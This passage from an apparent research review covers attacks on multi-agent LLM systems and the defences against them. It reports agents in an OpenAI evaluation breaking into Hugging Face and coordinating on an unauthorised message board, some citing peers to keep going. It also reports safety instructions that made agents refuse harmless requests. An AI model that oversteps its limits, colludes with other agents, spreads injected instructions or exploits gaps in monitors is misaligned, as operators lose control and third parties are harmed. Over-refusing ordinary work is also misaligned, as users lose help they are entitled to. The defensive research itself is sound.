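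Resistance to the action texts varied between models, and general ability did not predict it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow the text even when it was in the model's own standing instructions, and it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with nothing to do were more susceptible than agents with a task, mainly because agents carrying the text forgot to pass it on when they were busy.

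Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions almost completely stopped this kind of spread, even when they searched for texts that could overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the text. In a simulated social network, where posts competed for attention and agents trusted one another less, the researchers found no text that spread well by persuasion alone. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, they found several attempts to spread such texts, but no evidence that any was very successful.

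The researchers tuned the texts mainly for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may understate what an attacker could do to other models. But the experiments favoured the attack in some ways, since agents started with little else to do and could rewrite their own standing instructions.

### Does it matter who reads whom?

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites NetSafe (Yu and colleagues, 2024) to support the view that network structure affects how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. Several of the experiments above also support this view. Self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history. With partial histories, one agent that failed to copy the instruction could stop the spread, whereas with a shared history later agents could still read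 the original.

The mind viruses also spread poorly in the programming team when the first carrier could reach only one other agent, which then had to infect the rest. The researchers had selected these texts in a group where every agent could reach every other, so the texts may have been badly suited to spreading through an intermediary.

However, more connections between agents do not always mean more danger. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared a single agent with groups of agents on several sets of harmful tasks. On tasks that involved operating a computer, its measure of harmful behaviour was 4.5% for a single agent, 9.1% for a star, 13.6% for a mesh and 15.9% for a chain. But on tasks in a web browser, the mesh scored lower than the other groups and lower than a single agent, which scored 10.0%.

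The paper attributes the mesh's advantage to agents seeing the whole task while they plan. In a chain, an agent may see only one harmless-looking step and be unable to recognise the purpose of the rest. When the harmful task was to write code, the chain refused at the planning stage only 8.1% of the time, and its harm score was 42.5%. These tests measure whether a group carries out a harmful task, not how far an instruction spreads. A mesh can make a harmful plan easier to recognise while also giving an infection more routes to spread.

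Group size also matters. In the experiment with altered knowledge, honest Vicuna agents gave false answers 42.3% of the time in a group of five and 28.8% of the time in a group of ten. Both groups had only one altered agent, so its messages were a smaller share of what the others read in the larger group. An attack that copies itself can offset this by turning more agents into senders.

### Influence without a visible instruction

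All of these attacks leave something that a person or a filter could in principle recognise, such as an order, a false claim or an altered image. *Thought Virus*, by Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), instead studies influence through subliminal associations. As Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the study, agents' preferences for particular animals shifted after harmless-looking discussions that contained specially selected tokens, and neither agent had to notice the influence.

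A harmful tendency might spread in the same way as a harmless liking for an animal. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson judges that such an attack would be much harder to filter or monitor than open persuasion. Filters that look for false claims or instructions might find neither in the conversation.

The idea comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. In the usual experiment, as *Subliminal Steering* (2026) explains, researchers tell one model that it loves owls, have it write lists of random numbers, and train a second model on those lists. If the second model then names owls more often than a model trained on ordinary lists, the preference has transferred. This method produced meaningful transfer in only one of the four models tested.

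*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), whose title refers to a training method that needs relatively little compute, also found the effect noisy. Small changes to the text around the examples could make it much stronger or weaker, and it disappeared when the researchers left out the standard chat formatting in both training and testing. These results are a reason for caution, but they don't show how reliable the conversational version is, because training changes a model's parameters and a conversation changes only its prompt.

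### Agents that cited their peers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some cited what the others were doing. Anderson recounts that OpenAI later presented one agent's reasoning at a conference, in which the agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Agents also used methods that others had posted, so contact affected what they could do. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction had made them more willing to defer.

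It is less clear whether contact made the agents more willing to attack or whether the board attracted agents already inclined to. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Such an agent might cite its peers to justify something it would have done anyway. METR's counts can't separate the two explanations because the agents on the board were not a random sample. Separating them would require a comparison with similar agents that had no access to the board. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so agents in ordinary use might respond differently to the same peers.

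## How can a group withstand malicious agents?

Other agents can check what a malicious member writes, a program can look for suspicious agents and cut them off, or the group can use a decision procedure that still works when some agents lie. A good defence must also let honest agents do their work.

### Agents that challenge or inspect messages

Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested two defences against faulty agents. The Challenger extends every agent's instructions so that each agent can question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds.

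The table shows programming scores for Self-collaboration, a chain in which an analyst, a coder and a tester work together.

| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into the coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The rewritten instructions lowered the team's performance by 32.9 points, and the two defences together restored 31.7 of them. The paper's headline claim that the defences recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance is based on this result, which comes from only one team of GPT-3.5 agents with a single faulty member. The defences also did little harm when every agent was honest.

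In May 2026, Luo, Zheng and colleagues set a harder test in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, with two malicious agents in each group of five. Both attackers argued for the same wrong answer, and each read the other's previous message. An attacker endorsed that message if a language model judged it persuasive, and otherwise tried a new argument. After three rounds, all five agents voted.

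The attackers did somewhat more damage when they cooperated. The groups were then right 30.3% of the time, compared with 35.7% when the attackers worked independently. The next table shows accuracy against cooperating attackers, averaged over MMLU, CommonsenseQA and a set of logic questions. STAR is Luo and colleagues' own defence.

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5-Nano | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
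| None | 16.9% | 17.9% | 56.2% |
| Challenger and Inspector | 47.7% | 21.2% | 60.9% |
| STAR | 67.9% | 60.2% | 80.6% |

The Challenger and Inspector added about 31 points with GPT-3.5 but only 3 with GPT-5-Nano, although both models did equally badly without a defence. One possible reason is that a newer model also writes more convincing false arguments. The earlier tests support this, since GPT-4o was more effective than GPT-3.5 as a malicious agent.

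### Correcting single sentences

STAR checks each message sentence by sentence, in four steps.

1. After each round, a program splits every agent's message into sentences.
2. A language model, the verifier, judges whether each sentence is true and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. It writes a correction for any sentence it judges false.
3. The program adds up the confidence scores of the false sentences. If the total is above a limit, it marks the agent as suspicious and puts the corrections into the agent's message.
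4. At the end, the program leaves the suspicious agents out of the vote.

In one example, the question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at the stadium. The right answer was "concert", but the attackers argued for "building". The verifier accepted the first two sentences of one attacker's message and rejected the third, the conclusion that the building's need for electricity was what mattered. Its confidence in that judgement was only 0.40, which became the attacker's suspicion score. According to the correction, the band needed power for its instruments, amplifiers and lighting.

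The attacker had already claimed in the first sentence that the band needed electricity because the building did, and the verifier accepted this with a confidence of 0.95. The scoring also penalizes long messages because it adds up the scores of doubtful sentences. An honest agent with three such sentences at 0.3 each would score 0.9, more than twice the attacker's score.

Even so, STAR raised average accuracy against cooperating attackers from 30.3% to 69.6% and reduced how often the attackers' chosen answer won from 67.2% to 19.2%. Most of the improvement came from the corrections. Accuracy was 42.5% without them and 62.7% without the exclusion from the vote.

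STAR identified more than 70% of the malicious agents in every test, but this figure does not count the honest agents it wrongly marked as suspicious. STAR roughly doubled the number of tokens used per question, while the Challenger and Inspector increased it by 40%.

The verifier may have helped partly by supplying the right answer, since it writes corrections as well as finding errors. Researchers could test this by having the verifier answer the same questions alone. The verifier also has no outside source to check claims against, so it can share a misconception with the agents it checks.

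### Finding attackers from the pattern of messages

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise attackers from what agents write and whom they write to. The program runs after each round of conversation.

1. The program represents the group as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line wherever one agent reads another. A text model turns everything an agent has written so far into a list of numbers that represents its content. It does the same for the messages sent along each line.
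2. A graph neural network, a type of model designed for such graphs, updates each agent's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours and of the messages between them. After one update, an agent's numbers reflect its neighbours. After two, they also reflect its neighbours' neighbours.
3. The network turns each agent's final numbers into a probability that the agent is an attacker.
4. The program cuts the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so the others no longer read that agent's messages.

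The connections between agents can provide information that a single message lacks. Suppose two agents argue for the same wrong answer, but one held it from the start and the other switched to it after reading the first agent's messages. Their latest messages may look alike, but the graph of connections shows who could have influenced whom.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents. They had chosen the attackers themselves, so they knew which agents to label as attackers. They then used the network on groups built from other models. The attackers spread wrong answers, tried to get other agents to misuse their tools, or passed on conclusions from false messages placed in their own memories.

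The table shows the share of agents that answered wrongly or behaved maliciously after three rounds in a star network, without and with G-Safeguard.

| Model | Wrong answers on MMLU | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% → 20.0% | 40.2% → 3.6% | 13.8% → 11.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.6% → 20.1% | 70.7% → 49.1% | 50.6% → 20.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.2% → 19.6% | 16.7% → 25.0% | 47.2% → 36.2% |
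| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% → 7.3% | 67.9% → 25.0% | 43.0% → 12.3% |

These rates include mistakes that agents made without being misled. On MMLU, 18.7% of the GPT-4o-mini agents were already wrong before they exchanged any messages, so a final rate of 20.0% means the defence stopped nearly all of the spread.

With Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, tool attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in all four network shapes tested. The defence had been trained on a different model's conversations and may have been less accurate on Claude's. If it cut off honest agents by mistake, fewer would have been left to contradict the attackers.

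G-Safeguard was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked in larger ones. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of misled agents from 50.8% to 11.5%. In Luo and colleagues' tests, it raised average accuracy against cooperating attackers to 59.3%, about ten points below STAR's.

### Telling infected agents from attackers

After an attacker is cut off, agents it has already persuaded may keep repeating its claims. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents infected, defining them as agents that the attacker does not control and that answered correctly at first but later gave a wrong or harmful answer.

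INFA-Guard extends G-Safeguard by estimating how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected. To detect changes over time, its network uses each agent's latest message, the difference from its previous message, and the average of all its messages so far.

It also assumes that infection must come from a neighbour. If the network suspects that an agent is infected but none of its neighbours looks dangerous, training adds a penalty:

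penalty = *P* × (1 − *A*)² × (1 − *I*)²

Here *P* is the estimated probability that the agent is infected, *A* is the highest probability that any neighbour is an attacker, and *I* is the highest probability that any neighbour is infected. If *P* is 0.8 and both *A* and *I* are 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour is very likely an attacker, with *A* at 0.9, the penalty falls below 0.01.

Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that every infected agent has an infected or malicious neighbour. They assume that a right answer can turn into a wrong one only because of such a neighbour. But models also abandon right answers when they review their own work, and by the definition above, an agent that did this would count as infected even if no other agent had influenced it.

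INFA-Guard replaces each attacker it finds with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. It keeps infected agents in the group but uses a language model to remove harmful content from their replies. This leaves all the links between agents in place. The table shows results on MMLU after three rounds.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: agents misled | GPT-4o-mini: majority right | Qwen3-235B: agents misled | Qwen3-235B: majority right |
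|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 60.0% | 58.3% | 38.3% |
| Challenger | 44.2% | 50.0% | 61.0% | 35.0% |
| Inspector | 19.2% | 62.7% | 50.7% | 44.0% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.5% | 81.7% | 22.7% | 78.3% |
| INFA-Guard | 15.0% | 85.0% | 20.0% | 81.7% |

INFA-Guard's lead over G-Safeguard here is small. Most of the published majority scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each test had about 60 questions. A lead of 3.3 points would then be a difference of two questions. INFA-Guard did better against memory attacks on GPT-4o-mini, where it left 6.1% of agents misled, compared with 18.0% for G-Safeguard.

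On average across all five kinds of test and both models, 43.1% of agents were misled with no defence, 16.0% with G-Safeguard and 10.2% with INFA-Guard. Replacing attackers with copies of honest agents also affects the majority vote, because each copy adds a vote, which helps if the copied agent is right and hurts if it is wrong.

### Testing a message before delivery

G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard need at least one round of conversation before they can act. By then, a message may already have led an agent to leak a password. In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) try to estimate a message's effect before any agent reads it.

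The program first turns each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages into a list of numbers. It adds the new message to the recipient's numbers, then uses a graph neural network to estimate how the change would spread, without running the agents. Each layer of the network stands for one round of conversation.

A second network has learned to reconstruct the numbers produced by ordinary, attack-free conversations. It should do badly on a state unlike any of those, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the message is dangerous. SAIGuard checks this error for each agent and for the group as a whole. The limit is

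median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where the median comes from the errors in ordinary conversations, and MAD is the median distance of those errors from that value. Suppose five ordinary messages produce errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9. The median is 1.2 and the MAD is 0.1, so the limit is about 1.64. SAIGuard would then flag the message with an error of 1.9, even though it was harmless.

If a flagged message comes from outside, SAIGuard blocks it. If someone has altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard deletes it and has the sender write it again. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if SAIGuard cut off the sender.

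Shi and colleagues tested groups of eight GPT-4o-mini agents. The table gives task accuracy, then attack success, averaged over four network shapes.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 84.6% / 19.3% | 87.3% / 9.4% | 88.0% / 8.5% |
| Tool attack | 40.2% / 54.1% | 66.9% / 18.1% | 88.2% / 9.6% |
| Memory attack | 52.7% / 51.2% | 77.8% / 39.7% | 94.3% / 3.4% |
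| Altered messages | 77.7% / 14.0% | 86.1% / 2.3% | 89.0% / 0.0% |
| Average | 63.8% / 34.6% | 79.5% / 17.4% | 89.8% / 5.4% |

Nearly all of SAIGuard's advantage comes from tool and memory attacks. Against prompt injection, it did about as well as G-Safeguard.

In the memory attacks, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the hostile messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were hostile. The 98.4% figure would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If three in eight of the test messages were hostile, as the set-up suggests, SAIGuard flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one message in a thousand were hostile, it would flag about ten harmless messages for each hostile one it caught.

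Because SAIGuard learns only from ordinary conversations, it might detect new kinds of attack. But it may also mistake an unfamiliar task for an attack, and it may miss a campaign that misleads a group with carefully chosen true statements, because such a campaign can look ordinary.

### How far can we trust these results?

Three of the studies tested G-Safeguard against memory attacks on GPT-4o-mini, using attacks based on the same earlier work. Their results differ widely.

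| Study | Attack success without G-Safeguard | Attack success with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16.3% | 10.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 38.3% | 18.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.2% | 39.7% |

The first and third rows are averages over four network shapes, while the second covers only random networks. That difference alone seems unlikely to explain why the attack was three times as successful in one study as in another. A defence's score evidently depends heavily on details of the set-up, and each team found that its own method did best overall.

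Papers also define "attack success" differently. Wang and colleagues count the agents that misbehave or answer wrongly, while Luo and colleagues count the questions on which the attackers' answer wins the vote. If two of five agents give the attackers' answer and the other three give the right one, attack success is 40% by the first measure and 0% by the second. If one more agent switches to the attackers' answer, the figures become 60% and 100%. Yang and colleagues found 13 evaluations that calculated an attack success rate, with different definitions of success.

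G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard were trained on labelled examples of attacks and tested on attacks of the same general kinds. A real attacker could try many messages against such a detector and keep the ones it missed. The models in these tests are also small or old by current standards, and the weak results of the Challenger and Inspector with GPT-5-Nano show that a defence may not work as well with a newer model.

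Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and found that 42 kept the same agents throughout, while the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents. In practice, agents may join, leave or start helpers while a job is running. They may also have ways to communicate besides messages, so blocking an agent's outgoing messages does not stop an attack if that agent can still write to a file that the others read.

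Attackers can target the defence itself. An Inspector reads and rewrites every message, so controlling it would give an attacker more influence than controlling an ordinary agent.

### Reaching agreement despite faulty members

Detection sometimes fails, so a group may need to reach a decision while some members are still lying. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may do anything, including telling different members different things. Classically, a group can tolerate Byzantine members if they make up less than a third of it.

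If up to *f* of a group's *n* members are faulty, they may stay silent, so an honest member cannot count on receiving more than *n* − *f* votes. Any two sets of *n* − *f* members have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. At least one of these shared members must be honest, because an honest member tells everyone the same thing and so prevents the two sets from reaching opposite decisions. This requires *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

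A group of seven can tolerate two faulty members. Each honest agent waits for five matching votes, and any two sets of five share at least three agents, at least one of whom is honest.

With three faulty members, the honest agents can count on only four votes. Suppose agents A and B want to approve a payment, and agents C and D want to reject it. Two of the faulty agents tell A and B that they approve but tell C and D that they reject. Each pair now counts four votes for its own side, so the group has made two opposite decisions.

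(Groups can tolerate more faulty members if everyone signs their messages and the messages reliably arrive on time.)

Most debates between language models avoid this problem because a single trusted program counts the votes, though the group then depends entirely on that program. Three liars among seven agents can still win a two-way vote if just one honest agent makes a mistake.

The classical condition allows honest members to agree, but it does not ensure that their answer is correct. Seven copies of a model that share a misconception can agree on it unanimously even if none of them is faulty. If the copies always give the same answer and are wrong on 20% of questions, the group is also wrong on 20%, however many copies vote.

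An attacker who can add members can exceed the limit, as in an ordinary vote. If one of two malicious agents in a group of seven starts a copy of itself, three of the eight members are malicious, which is too many.

### Giving suspected liars less weight

A group can reduce a suspected liar's influence without removing the liar. In a group of seven with three liars, the liars win a majority vote if one honest agent mistakenly sides with them. If each liar has only half a vote, they need two honest agents to do so.

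STAR ignores a suspicious agent's vote entirely, which raised accuracy against cooperating attackers from 62.7% to 69.6%. Jamshidi's defence instead lowers its weights gradually, and the weights on their own brought only a small gain in accuracy.

Both methods depend on the checker that decides whom to trust. If it wrongly suspects honest agents, malicious agents gain influence. When reputation is based on past answers, an attacker can also answer honestly until a decision comes up that it wants to change.

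### Labels that show where a message came from

Some attacks work because an agent treats another agent's text as an order from someone with authority. The harness can label messages that come from other agents. Lee and Tiwari proposed such labels as a defence against self-copying instructions, for use alongside other safeguards.

Jing and colleagues describe ways to separate a user's text from instructions with higher authority. Structured queries keep instructions apart from other text, and signed prompts mark the instructions that an agent may follow. In both cases, the software has to control the marking, or an attacker could fake it in a message.

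A label that correctly identifies a message's sender can still mislead. In the simulated chemistry laboratory, the manager reworded the attack and passed it to the robot's operator. Labelling the order as the manager's would have been accurate, but might have made the operator more willing to obey. The label would also have to show where the request began, which is hard to preserve when each agent rewrites it.

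Labels can affect honest discussion too. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, agents copied a peer's answer more often when the prompt showed who had given it.

### Do defences make agents less cooperative?

An agent that refuses every unusual request would be hard to attack but not very useful. Peigné and colleagues measured this trade-off for two kinds of defence in the simulated laboratory.

One defence was a general safety instruction. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop malicious instructions from spreading. The other defence was a "vaccine", a false memory of receiving a malicious request and handling it safely. In one such memory, someone asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to a particular address. The agent refused in both versions, and in the active version it also warned the other agents.

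The researchers measured cooperation by sending agents harmless but odd requests and counting how many the agents accepted. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Attacks that failed | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

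The instructions made agents much less cooperative, while the vaccines did not. The effect was strongest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With either instruction, every attack on it failed, so a test of security alone would have shown complete success. But the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instruction and 16.7% with the active one.

How well the defences worked depended on the model. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which resisted half of the attacks with or without it, while the active vaccine raised that share to 86.1%. Both instructions made GPT-3.5 easier to attack, though with only 36 runs per condition this may be chance.

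These models are all old now, and the study used only 12 attack messages in one imagined laboratory. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and Peigné and colleagues suggest measuring how well the whole group completes its work.

### Recovering after an attack

Stopping an attack from spreading does not undo what it has already changed. Yang and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

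Suppose an agent reads a malicious email on Monday and saves a note that a supplier has a new bank account. A second agent uses the note to write a payment plan. A third starts a helper agent and gives it both the plan and a password. On Wednesday, a detector identifies the first agent and cuts it off, but the false account number is still in the plan and in the helper's memory, and the helper still has the password.

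To recover, someone has to find everything that came from the email, correct it, cancel the password and check that no false copy remains. Restoring Sunday's backup would remove the false notes but also two days of legitimate work, and it would not reverse a payment. Jing and colleagues conclude that a group is much harder to roll back than a single agent, because the agents share memory and pass messages along many routes.

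Unlike most defences, INFA-Guard tries to correct infected agents as well as removing attackers. But it corrects only their replies, so a false note in a shared file could mislead them again later.

Finding every affected note requires a record of where each piece of information came from. Yang and colleagues identified 20 evaluations that examined full records of what the agents did, but only one explicitly mapped how each event depended on earlier ones. Without such a map, an investigator may see that one agent read the email and another later made a payment, but not whether the email caused the payment.
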